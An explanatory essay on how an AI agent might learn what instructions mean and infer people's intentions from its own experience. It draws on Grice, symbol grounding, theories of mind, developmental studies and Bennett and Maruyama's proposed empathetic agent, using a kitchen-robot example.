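# How AI agents can learn what instructions mean and infer what others intend from their own experience

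## What it means to understand an instruction or an action

To understand an instruction is to know what its words mean and what the person giving it wants done. To understand an action is to know what the person doing it is trying to achieve. People do both so easily that they notice the difficulty mainly when they try to build a machine that can do the same. One approach relies on the machine's own experience. An agent that has acted in the world can connect words to what it has seen and done, and it can infer what other people intend by working out what goal it would have had if it had acted as they did. Bennett and Maruyama have proposed an agent that would do both.

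A robot and a person are in a kitchen. A blue mug, a blue bowl and a green mug are on the counter, with a kettle to the left and a sink to the right. The person says, "Could you pass me the blue one?"

Taken literally, the words are a question about what the robot can do, and they mention a blue thing, which could be either the mug or the bowl. But the speaker almost certainly wants the robot to hand her an object, and if she has just switched on the kettle, that object is probably the mug. Now suppose that she says nothing, picks up the green mug and turns to the left. The robot must infer her purpose from her movement alone. She may be making tea, or she may only be clearing a space on the counter.

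A robot could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others. A robot that had perfect English but no other ability might answer "Yes" and stay where it was. Another might hand over the right mug because it had learned well how people make tea, even if it had never learned what "blue" refers to.

### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) distinguished what words mean from what a person means by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains sentence meaning as what a sentence means in general, apart from any use of it. Speaker meaning is what a particular person means by uttering the sentence on a particular occasion, which Grice thought depends entirely on what the speaker intends.

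Someone who means something intends her audience to respond partly because they recognise that intention. Suppose a driver at night flashes her lights at an oncoming car whose lights are off. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, partly because he recognises that she intends him to believe it. Grice contrasted such cases with Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod intended Salome to believe that John was dead, and to recognise that intention. But he did not *mean* that John was dead, because the head was reason enough for her to believe it, whatever she thought about his intentions.

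In Grice's 1968 revision of the analysis, a person who says "Close the door" intends the hearer to think that she intends the door to be closed. She also intends him to form his own intention to close it, partly because of hers. On this account, an instruction involves one agent recognising another's intention and adopting it. A robot that mapped the sound of "close the door" straight onto a motor routine would shut the door without recognising or adopting the speaker's intention.

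Grice argued that hearers can work out what a speaker means, even when it differs from what the sentence means, because people in conversation expect one another to cooperate. They expect each other to say as much as the purpose requires and no more, to say what they have grounds to think true, and to be relevant and clear. In his best-known example, someone says he is low on gas and his companion replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't entail that the station is open, but it would be useless if the station were closed, so the hearer concludes that the speaker thinks it is open. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, for example by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", but he would contradict himself if he denied something the sentence strictly entails. The request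 in the kitchen works the same way. Everybody present knows that the robot can pass things, so asking whether it can would be pointless, and the robot should take the question as a request.

All of this reasoning assumes that the two parties share a goal and know that they share it. The robot cannot assume this about the silent person turning left with the green mug. She is not trying to tell the robot anything, so rather than infer what she wants it to recognise, it can only infer what would explain her actions.

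Grice's analysis has many critics. One objection is that people mostly grasp a sentence at once, without any reasoning about intentions that they could report. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer constructed cases in which a speaker satisfies Grice's conditions while hiding a further intention from the hearer, and he concluded that the intentions behind a speaker's meaning must be common knowledge between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* outlines two alternatives that put less weight on intentions, one based on the function of expressions and the other on the social norms of language. These disputes are about how to define speaker meaning, and however they are resolved, the robot still has to get from "the blue one" to what the person wants. In his later work, Grice held that speakers of a language implicitly follow rules that link its sentences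 to what people can mean by them, and he did not try to reduce sentence meaning to speakers' intentions alone. The robot therefore needs to know English as well as something about the person.

### Tying words to the world

Even knowing English is a problem for a machine that has encountered only words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. They answer with wavelengths, hexadecimal colour values, or the rods and cones of the eye. Children learn the word through experience with red things, without needing any of that knowledge. A word's grounding is its link to what it stands for in perception and action.

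Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a machine could get such links. He was criticizing the theory that thinking consists in manipulating symbols, which are arbitrary tokens combined by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An outsider can interpret the tokens as being about horses or mugs, but that interpretation comes from the outsider's head, just as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers. Harnad compared the machine to someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to further entries. A person who already speaks another language might decipher the Chinese with great effort, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. But Harnad thought the task impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even with all of Chinese literature available.

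Harnad's proposed solution has three layers. The lowest consists of iconic representations, internal copies of what an object projects onto the senses, which let a system judge whether two views are alike. They do not let it name anything, because views of one kind of thing shade into views of another. To name things, the system needs the second layer, categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. In the third layer, the names of the categories serve as elementary symbols, which the system can combine into new ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. A robot that has learned "blue" and "mug" in this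 way could likewise pick out a blue mug without having seen one before.

Whether an engineer should care about grounding depends on which problem the word refers to. Harnad wanted symbols with intrinsic meaning, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains as meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpretation. Harnad conceded in a note that this is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that an AI system doesn't need grounding if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance required, though he suspected that robots would perform better with it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) separates the philosophical puzzle from the practical job of finding settings that link words to kinds of object. It argues that the practical job can be done but doesn't produce understanding, because the programmers decide from outside what counts as success. Alberts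 (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, similarly distinguishes a stronger from a weaker reading of the problem and recommends that robot builders pursue the weaker one. That seems the right choice for the kitchen robot, because people can check whether it reaches for the blue mug when they ask for it, though this doesn't show whether "blue mug" means anything to the robot.

Harnad also set motor skills aside, assuming that his account of the senses would also apply to movement. This is a large omission for an agent that learns by acting, which may grip, fill and carry a mug as well as look at it. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, included movement from the start. He argued that during an experience, attention picks out one aspect of it, such as a shape or a sound, and memory stores a record of the brain activity behind that aspect. Records of the same kind collect into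 what he called a simulator, which can later re-create the aspect when the thing itself is absent. Thinking of a mug then means partly re-running the seeing and handling of mugs. Barsalou was rejecting the view, held by most theories of his time, that the brain translates perception into a separate, amodal code, whose symbols bear no resemblance to the experiences that produced them.

The records come from touch and the sense of one's own body, so a word such as "lift" can draw on what lifting is like. They also come from introspection, for which Barsalou's examples include *hungry*, *happy* and *compare*. If he is right, words for what people want or feel rest partly on having been in such states, and a robot that has never been hungry would lack part of the basis for understanding "hungry". He also objected to hybrid schemes that attach perceptual memories to amodal symbols, among which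 he included Harnad's earlier work. He argued that if the memories alone connect a thought to the world, the extra symbols are redundant. He acknowledged that his own theory does not specify why attention settles on some features and not others, or how the mind divides the world into categories. An engineer would have to supply both.

### Policy, reward, goal and intent

AI researchers describe behaviour in terms that sound like everyday psychology but have narrower meanings. A goal is the state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, given its situation and its goal. It is often written π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. The robot's policy for getting the blue mug into the person's hand is to reach when the mug is on the counter and to let go once the person has hold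 of it. A reward is a numerical score for an outcome. Engineers train agents to maximise a reward, and researchers who model people often assume that people maximise one too.

A policy can look as though it serves a goal that the agent does not have. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a hypothetical robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue. But each time it enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. An agent with the goal of reducing blue would destroy the projector. In ordinary rooms, firing at what looks blue and trying to reduce the amount of blue lead to the same shots, so watching the robot there could not show which it was doing.

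Intent is the goal that a person or agent has in saying or doing something, as distinct from the literal words or movements. The person asked for a blue thing, but her intent was to have a mug for her tea. An intent is more specific than a wish. She may wish for tea, a tidy counter and an early night, but only some of these wishes explain why she spoke.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what turns a wish into an intention. Some formal logics treat intention as a basic notion and leave it undefined, as *Intention is commitment with expectation* notes. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define it in simpler terms, as choosing a goal and sticking to that choice. They make this precise by stating when the agent can give up the goal. In the strictest version, as *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* summarises it, the agent keeps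 the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. A looser version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds, so a person stops looking for a mug when she no longer wants tea. Cohen and Levesque also wanted to distinguish intended results from foreseen side effects. She knows that boiling the kettle will steam up the window, but she does not intend that and will not try again if the window stays clear.

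The rival view, which *Intention beyond desire* (2023) calls classical desire theory, has no role for commitment. It holds that a rational agent weighs all its desires at every step and takes the action with the highest expected value. The choice between these views affects how we should interpret behaviour. If someone committed to making tea finds the kettle empty, she will fill it and carry on, so her response is evidence of her goal. Someone who reconsiders everything at each step may give up on the tea and wash the mug instead.

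### How one mind understands another

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and knowledge to others and to predict from these what they will do. There are three main accounts of how people do this. An exchange in a corner shop, described in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding* (Wallis, 2022), shows how two of them differ. A customer asks, "Do you sell stamps?" and the assistant replies, "First or second class?" The customer easily understands the reply, even though it does not answer the question.

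The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying learned knowledge about how minds work, much as a scientist applies a theory. On this view, the customer reasons that the assistant thinks she wants stamps, has some he would like to sell, and must know which kind she wants before he can sell them. An engineer who accepts this account would build a model of people separate from the robot's own decision-making. The model might be a set of explicit rules linking beliefs and desires to actions, or a network that has learned such regularities from records of human behaviour. In the kitchen, it might include the generalisation that people who carry a mug towards a kettle usually want a hot drink. The robot doesn't need to have made a drink itself, but somebody has to write the rules or collect the data, and the model will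 be poor wherever these are sparse.

Simulation theory, which the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed and which Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman later connected with mirror neurons, does not require the body of knowledge. It holds that people understand others by running their own decision-making as if in the other's place. Wallis's customer imagines being the assistant and finds that she would ask "First or second class?" if she had stamps to sell, but that the question would be senseless if she had none. She concludes that the shop sells stamps. In the engineer's version, the policy that normally drives the robot's arm is also used to interpret the person. The robot disconnects the arm, feeds the person's situation into the policy, and tries out various goals until it finds one under which it would itself have picked up the green mug and turned left. An agent's own policy, when used to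 model how someone else chooses, is called a self-model. The engineer does not have to build a second model, but the self-model will mislead the robot wherever the person does not choose as the robot would.

Wallis accepts that both approaches can work, and mentions conversational systems built on them, but he complains that the algorithms become very complex and that reasoning from first principles takes a lot of computation. He leans towards enactivism, the view that a mind consists more of skilled interaction with the world than of inner descriptions of it. Some enactivists hold that people perceive the intentions of others directly, seeing that someone is making tea as immediately as they see that her mug is green. Wallis's favourite comparison is with the thermostat, which controls the temperature of a house without containing any description of the house. An enactivist engineer would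 leave out the step in which the robot infers a goal. Through long practice with people, the robot would learn to respond directly to what they do, for example by moving away from the kettle when a person turns left with a mug.

The three robots would differ most when the person is wrong about something. Suppose the kettle is broken, and the robot knows this but she does not. The robot with a theory of people can record that she believes the kettle works. The simulating robot has to run its policy on her belief without using its own knowledge that the kettle is broken; otherwise it will conclude that nobody walking towards the kettle could want tea. The enactivist's robot represents neither her belief nor her goal, so it can warn her only if its practice with people has included a similar enough situation.

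## Whether an agent needs experience of its own

Anyone building the kitchen robot has to decide what it will learn from. It could practise lifting mugs and filling kettles until it does both well, watch recordings of people making tea, or only read about tea. Practice takes the most time and equipment, because robots are slow and break things, while text is plentiful and easy to get. So the builder will want to know what a robot would fail to understand if it had never acted, or had never even seen a kitchen.

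Theories of the mind differ on whether an agent needs experience of its own. In Barsalou's theory and simulation theory, a robot draws on what it has done itself, which is a reason to have it practise. In theory-theory, it can learn about people from any source. Psychologists have tested these ideas by giving only some infants and apes a particular experience, and by studying adults whose bodies rule out an experience that most people have.

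### Neurons active in both doing and seeing

In macaque monkeys, some neurons in the premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements, are active both when the monkey performs a goal-directed action and when it watches someone else perform one. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that observers understand actions through these mirror neurons. As Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) summarise the proposal in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, the observer's brain translates the movements it sees into the motor commands that would produce them. Observers would then understand the action without further inference, because they know what they are doing when they perform it themselves.

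A robot could work this way, with one network that drives its arm and also responds to the sight of people's arms. But recordings from monkeys do not show that the motor activity produces the understanding. A monkey might recognise a grasp by sight and only then activate its own program for grasping, just as a person might recognise a picture of a dog and then think of the word "dog". Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue that some of the motor activity in human observers results from recognition. To find out whether performing an action helps an observer understand it, experimenters have to vary how much the observer has performed it.

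### Three-month-olds with sticky mittens

Three-month-old infants cannot yet reach smoothly for a toy and grasp it, so an experimenter can give some of them their first experience of doing so. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants’ perception of others’ actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) tested 30 infants using mittens with Velcro palms. A ball and a teddy bear had matching Velcro, so an infant could pick up a toy by swiping at it. Each infant wore the mittens for 200 seconds, half of them before watching an adult reach for toys and half afterwards.

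The adult, who wore a similar mitten, repeatedly grasped one of two toys on a stage until the infant's looking time fell by half. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. In the trials that followed, the adult grasped either the same toy in its new place or the other toy in the old place. Infants look longer at what they find new, so an infant who had understood the reach as directed at the toy should look longer when the toy changed. Eleven of the 15 infants who had practised first did so, compared with only 4 of the 15 who had not yet practised.

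Among the infants who practised first, those who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens on also tended to respond more strongly to a change of toy (*r* = 0.57). The response did not correlate significantly with how long they had looked at the toys overall, or with how well they had handled them bare-handed. This counts against the idea that the mittens merely drew attention to the toys, or that the more advanced infants did better at everything.

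Sommerville and colleagues left open whether watching someone else use the mittens would have worked as well. In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward had 30 three-month-olds practise and 30 watch, and found that practising had an effect that watching did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck's (2020) review of 17 studies, *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reports that Gerson and Woodward also found that this effect disappeared when the adult reached for toys the infants had not practised with.

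The review concludes that training with sticky mittens reliably improves how infants perceive other people's actions, but finds only weak evidence that it improves their own reaching, its original purpose. The gain in understanding therefore probably doesn't come from greater skill. In another experiment in the review, infants trained with sticky mittens could tell an efficient reach from one that arced over an obstacle that was no longer there. Infants whose mittens did not stick could not, although they had toys in front of them and could move their arms just as freely. It seems to matter that the infant's movement achieves something. For a robot, this would mean recording each action together with its result, since a log of joint angles alone would be like training with mittens that did not stick.

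But infants understand something about reaching even without the training. In a later series of five experiments, untrained infants were also sensitive to efficiency. When the researchers pooled these with the earlier experiments, the effect was larger in trained infants, so practice seems to have strengthened an understanding that infants already had.

### Using one's own eyes to judge what others see

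Knowing what someone believes is harder than knowing what she is reaching for. It is also harder to test, because someone who predicts behaviour correctly may be relying on a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without considering anyone's beliefs. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that avoids this problem, now known as the goggles test. The subject tries on an unfamiliar pair of goggles that are either clear or opaque, then watches someone else wear a pair that looks the same. The wearer behaves identically in both cases, so the subject can work out whether the wearer can see only from their own experience with the goggles.

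Researchers ran a version of this with 36 infants aged 18 months. For five minutes, an experimenter held a black cloth between each infant's eyes and various toys. Half of the infants had an opaque cloth, and the rest had one that looked the same but that they could see through. All the infants then watched the same video, in which a puppet put a toy into the left of two boxes and an actor put on a blindfold that looked like the same cloth. The puppet took the toy away while the actor was wearing the blindfold. She then removed it, and a light and a chime signalled that she was about to reach through one of two windows, each leading to a box. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked.

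Of the 18 infants who had found the cloth opaque, 14 looked first to the left window, as though they expected the actor to search where she wrongly believed the toy was. Only 6 of the 18 who had seen through the cloth looked there first. The experimenters acknowledged that the infants might have linked not seeing with searching in the old place, without attributing a belief to the actor.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted the method for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some apes first saw objects disappear behind an opaque screen, while others saw objects stay visible behind a screen that looked the same from a distance. They all then watched a video in which a person in an ape-like costume hid an object from a human actor. While the actor was behind the screen, the costumed character moved the object to a second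 box and then took it away. When the actor came back and reached between the boxes, the apes who had learned that the screen was opaque spent more of their time looking at the box where he had last seen the object. The apes who had seen through the screen showed no preference.

This evidence is limited. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the actor's reach, and the difference appeared in total looking time (*p* = 0.033) but not in which box they looked at first (*p* = 0.46). Kano and colleagues had predicted an effect on both measures, though they note that total looking time has also given more consistent results in studies of humans.

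Heyes had objected that the see-through cloth in the infant study might have made infants less distracted by the blindfold, and so more likely to notice the toy leaving. Kano and colleagues checked where their apes had looked throughout the video and found no such difference between the groups. They could not rule out a subtler explanation, in which an ape learns that a screen blocks the line between an eye and an object, and combines this with a rule about how agents behave when something blocks their line of sight. The ape would then be using its own experience to learn about the screen, without attributing any experience of seeing to the actor.

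Other tests with animals have had mixed results. Kano and colleagues report that chimpanzees who had tried out visors or masks did not prefer to beg from the person who could see. But when competing for food, chimpanzees did steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

The alternative explanation may not matter much for the robot. If it has looked through a frosted cupboard door and seen the mugs, it can infer that a person on the same side can see them too, whichever explanation holds. It could make the same inference if someone had told it that the door was see-through. In the online part of their study with adults, *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann (2023) described the blindfolds in writing, and participants had to show that they could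 work out what a wearer would see. Experience is one way to learn such facts, and it may be the best one for an infant who cannot read.

Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann tested whether other people's beliefs affect us even when they don't matter to our task. Their 234 participants, some online and some in a laboratory, pressed a button when they detected an object at one of two places. In the online experiment, they responded about 47 milliseconds faster when the object was where they expected it. The blindfolded woman's belief made no difference. When the task was to detect where she reached, participants' own knowledge of the object's location biased their responses. So even adults who know what another person can see do not automatically take her view into account, and their own knowledge can interfere when they try.

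### How well the infant findings have held up

The blindfold study borrowed its video from an earlier experiment with 25-month-olds that has been difficult to replicate. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* notes that the original data came from only 20 infants, 10 in each of two conditions. In the first condition, the actor saw the object go into its final hiding place and missed only its removal. In the second, she also missed its move from one box to the other. Kano and colleagues report that later attempts with infants and adults have generally reproduced the first condition's result but not the second's.

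This pattern is worrying because in the first condition, the place where the actor believes the object to be is also the last place it was. An infant who just stared there would seem to understand the actor's false belief. In the second condition the two places differ, and some studies found that people looked at the wrong box more often than chance would predict.

The blindfold study with infants used the first, easier arrangement. Both groups watched the same video, so a habit of looking at the last hiding place cannot by itself explain why they differed. But the study was small, and it relied on a method that has often failed elsewhere. The ape study used the harder arrangement, so it is a somewhat better test despite the missing data.

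Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report a much larger test, which many laboratories ran as part of the ManyBabies2 project. They tested whether people look in different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is, which is a simpler test than one of false belief. The 703 adults did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated the agent's goal. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task failed to bring it out.

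The claim that toddlers use their own experience to track what others believe therefore needs stronger evidence. The mitten findings, which are about goals, have held up better, so they are the better infant research for an engineer to cite in support of learning by doing.

### People born without arms

If understanding an action requires simulating it with one's own motor system, people born without arms should find it hard to understand what others do with their arms. The parts of their motor cortex that would normally control the arms control neighbouring parts of the body instead. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if these people do as well as everyone else on a task, motor simulation is not necessary for that task.

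Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared eight people born with absent or severely shortened arms with 27 others of similar age. In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, and participants saw each clip in 14 versions, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds long. The experimenters counted how many versions each person had to see before naming the action correctly. The median was 4.3 for the first group and 4.7 for the second. The data were about six times more likely if the first group was at least as good as the second than if it was worse.

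A harder test gave a different result. Participants watched videos that showed an actor only as 12 moving dots, one for each main joint. The seven people who had legs but not typical arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group. On 20 actions that did not depend on the arms, such as walking backwards, they scored 18, against 17 for the comparison group. The eighth person, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the dots must have caused the difficulty.

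In an earlier study with only five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that sight alone could be enough even for the dots, because two of the five had done well. With more participants they changed their minds. They now suggest that people usually recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored visual description. When the match fails, covert imitation keeps the movement in memory a little longer, as repeating a phone number under one's breath does. This gives the observer time to work out what the movement was. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think it less likely that people born without arms have developed unusually good vision to compensate, partly because some patients who lose motor abilities later in life also recognise actions normally. One such patient, J.R., recognised actions as fast and accurately as other people even as his motor regions wasted away over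 three years.

*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* also describes people with congenital facial paralysis who recognise expressions efficiently although they cannot make them. People take longer to judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the position would be awkward for their own hand, and psychologists have usually taken this as a sign that they imagine moving it. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same delay in a man born without arms. Similarly, a robot may have trouble interpreting awkward movements even if it does not use its own motor policy to interpret them.

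These findings are evidence against the strongest claim made for mirror neurons, but they don't show that a creature that had never acted would understand action. People born without arms eat, work and pick things up with their feet or mouths, so they know what it is to want an object and get it. When they watch someone else's hands, the parts of their brains that control their own feet and mouths become active. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this brain activity comes after people recognise the action, so it can't be how they recognise it, though it may still affect how they interpret it. This is encouraging for the robot, because a gripper and plenty of watching may be enough for it to recognise what human hands do.

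### Learning from text alone

Someone blind from birth can know that bananas are yellow only because other people have told her, but she knows what a banana is from her own senses. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, may learn only from what people have written. Many recent models also learn from images or from carrying out tasks, but the text-only case shows most clearly how much can be learned from words alone.

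In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nothing can learn to truly understand language from text alone. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts their best-known thought experiment, which asks whether a deep-sea octopus that has never been on land could learn to take the place of one of two people by intercepting their conversation through an underwater cable. The octopus may learn which replies usually follow which remarks. But if the other person described a new predicament and asked for help, it would have to find a suitable reply without knowing what any of the objects were. Bender and Koller also argued that a system that had read only source code could not learn to do a compiler's job, because the code does not contain instructions for interpreting it.

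One reply is that text contains clues about how to interpret it. Programmers write tests, such as a line that sets *x* to 3 followed by one asserting that *x* equals 3, and their assertions are usually true. Ordinary speech offers similar clues because, as Grice observed, we expect people to say what they have grounds to think true. If enough people write that the blue mug is the one by the kettle, a reader can learn that the two phrases refer to the same thing.

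Merrill and colleagues asked how much a learner could get from such clues under ideal conditions. They write ⟦*e* | κ⟧ for the value of an expression *e* in a context κ, the text on either side of it. The learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. The learner must build a representation of each expression from a finite number of answers. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then tell from any two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense. If it always can, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

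Their first theorem shows that the learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression in question, and represents the expression by the position of the first match. The search must end, because the expression equals itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

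The second theorem shows that this can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs that check whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*. *M* is fixed within each language but unknown to the learner, and it may be infinite, in which case the check always gives "true". If a learner has tried values of *n* up to 1,000 and the answer has been "true" every time, *M* could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and the learner cannot tell which. It must therefore represent the check in the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them when *n* is 1,001. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because *M* could still be finite but larger than every number tried.

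The proof holds for any learner, however powerful, but only if the learner must never make a mistake, in contexts of any length. If *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. They also point out that the theorem would apply if the values were speakers' intentions and the oracle answered questions about those.

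The second theorem probably does not show a need for experience either. Suppose a robot could run the programs itself but could not look up *M*. Each run would give it information about one value of *n*, just as the oracle does, so no finite number of runs would solve its problem. The learner fails because it has finite evidence about an infinite range of cases, and an agent that learns by acting also has finite evidence. Direct experience would help only if it revealed *M* itself.

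The first theorem, by contrast, gives some support to the view that meaning lies in the relations among words. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, and language models learn from patterns of this kind. In a transparent language, the learner can work out exactly which expressions are equivalent without ever encountering what they refer to. But like someone with only Harnad's dictionary, it still doesn't know what they refer to. The robot might learn that "the blue one" and "the mug by the kettle" refer to the same thing and still not know which object to pick up.

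Others argue that what a word means depends on the community of people who use it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. On this view, a language model that uses "elm" as we do might refer to elms for the same reason. Whether a machine can belong to the community in the required sense is disputed. Even if it can, this argument only explains what the model's words refer to. Following an instruction can take more than that, since Putnam would still have needed help to fetch an elm branch.

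### What the robot should learn from

The robot can learn a good deal about intent from text, such as that people carry mugs to kettles when they want tea, and that "Could you pass me the blue one?" is a request. Nothing in these studies suggests that it needs to have drunk tea to learn this. To find the blue mug, it must also have learned to connect words with what its camera shows. That takes pictures or experience in a kitchen as well as text, but it doesn't obviously require having handled mugs.

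Watching should also be enough for recognising most of what the woman does, as long as the robot can see her clearly. Its own movements might help when she has her back turned, although a second camera might help more. The case for doing over watching is strongest when a learner has little other experience of the action, as with the three-month-olds. The infant studies don't show how much practice would add for a robot already trained on thousands of hours of video. Practice can teach the robot how *this* kettle behaves, which it can't learn from general recordings, though somebody in the house could tell it.

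None of the experiments tests Barsalou's suggestion that understanding words such as "hungry" depends on having been in the state they describe. The infants, the apes and the adults born without arms had all been hungry, wanted things and tried to get them. They differed only in whether they had had one particular experience, so these studies leave open whether something that had never wanted anything could understand what it is for a person to want a cup of tea.

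## Specifying meaning as a rule over one's own experience

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) describes an agent that has drives, learns rules from what it senses and does, and uses those rules to interpret both words and actions. Bennett and Maruyama assume that an agent can work out what a person wants only if it has wanted similar things itself. They did not build or test the agent, and they give no algorithm for finding the rules. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in June 2022.

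They were interested mainly in ethics. Nobody can list the right response to every situation, so they wanted an agent that could learn from people what counts as ethical. They then used the same construction for the meanings of words.

### From examples to a rule

Let *S* be the set of all sentences that describe situations, and *R* the set of all sentences that describe responses, including doing nothing. Some pairs of a situation *s* and a response *r* are appropriate, and together they form the set

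*D* = {(*s*, *r*) ∈ *S* × *R* : (*s*, *r*) is appropriate}.

A robot could store *D* as a long list of what to do when, but it would then be a mimic, with no response to any situation missing from the list. It could instead store a rule *c*, a sentence that is true of a pair exactly when the pair belongs to *D*. Given a new situation, it can then look for a response that makes *c* true, and it can give *c* as its reason. Bennett and Maruyama call *c* the agent's intent. They also use "intent" for the parts of *c* that explain a particular choice, which is closer to the everyday sense. A household robot's *c* might cover safety, tidiness and hot drinks, but only the part about drinks explains why it passed someone a mug.

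The robot has to learn *c* from examples. A teacher gives it an ostensive definition, which is a set *O<sub>D</sub>* of appropriate pairs covering only some situations *O<sub>S</sub>*. The robot looks for a sentence that is necessary and sufficient to reproduce these examples. In the situations *O<sub>S</sub>*, the sentence must allow every response in the examples and no others.

Usually, many sentences will pass this test but have different implications for other situations. Bennett and Maruyama have the agent choose the weakest sentence, the one that asserts as little as possible. They argue that this sentence is the most likely to hold in all of *S*, and they regard the principle as a form of Ockham's razor. They also claim that the weakest sentence captures causes and leaves out coincidences, because it mentions only what is needed to reproduce the examples. All of this depends on how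 representative the examples are, and Bennett and Maruyama don't say how to tell whether they are representative enough.

### One rule for speaking and listening

If the robot's rules were written in English, the robot would be like Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Bennett and Maruyama therefore write *c* in perceptual symbols, an idea they take from Barsalou. In a computer, perceptual symbols are patterns of bits that record the states of its sensors and motors.

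They illustrate this with machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. A situation might be the instruction to jump to a certain address, and the response is the resulting change in the computer. All the correct pairings make up the instruction set. The sentence *c* that describes them is physically present in the arrangement of the logic gates. Programmers build assembly language on top of machine code, and languages such as Python on top of that. Bennett and Maruyama propose that natural language could be specified in the same way, in terms of an agent's sensorimotor states.

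For single words, this account draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a symbol has three parts. The sign is what someone perceives, such as the sound "mug", and the referent is the mug itself. The interpretant is the sign's effect on whoever perceives it, which links the sign to the referent. In the robot, the interpretant is *c*, which connects the sound of the word with stored records of how mugs look, how much they weigh and how they feel in the gripper.

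When the robot hears "mug", the situation includes the sound, the speaker and the rest of the sentence, and the appropriate response is to recall those records. Under the same rule, when the robot wants to mention a mug, the appropriate response is to produce a sign that this listener is likely to interpret correctly. To interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "the blue one", the robot finds every symbol for which the speaker's behaviour would have been appropriate in that situation. Once it knows enough words, it can learn others by listening to people talk to each other.

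### Mirror symbols

The robot can also apply its rules to actions. A mirror symbol is active both when the agent does something and when it sees someone else do it. Bennett and Maruyama named it after mirror neurons, though an engineer could build one even if those neurons contribute nothing to human understanding.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen picks up a mug and turns towards the kettle. The robot represents what she does as a pair (*s*, *r*), just as it would represent its own action. It then finds the parts of its own *c* that would have led it to choose *r* in situation *s*. If it would have done this to make tea, it concludes that she is making tea. Bennett and Maruyama say the agent knows why it would choose a response and assumes the other agent is the same. They believe this could also produce empathy.

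The first step is hard because the robot's camera shows a human arm from the outside, while its own records of grasping come from its gripper and motors. Bennett and Maruyama do not explain how the robot would match the two.

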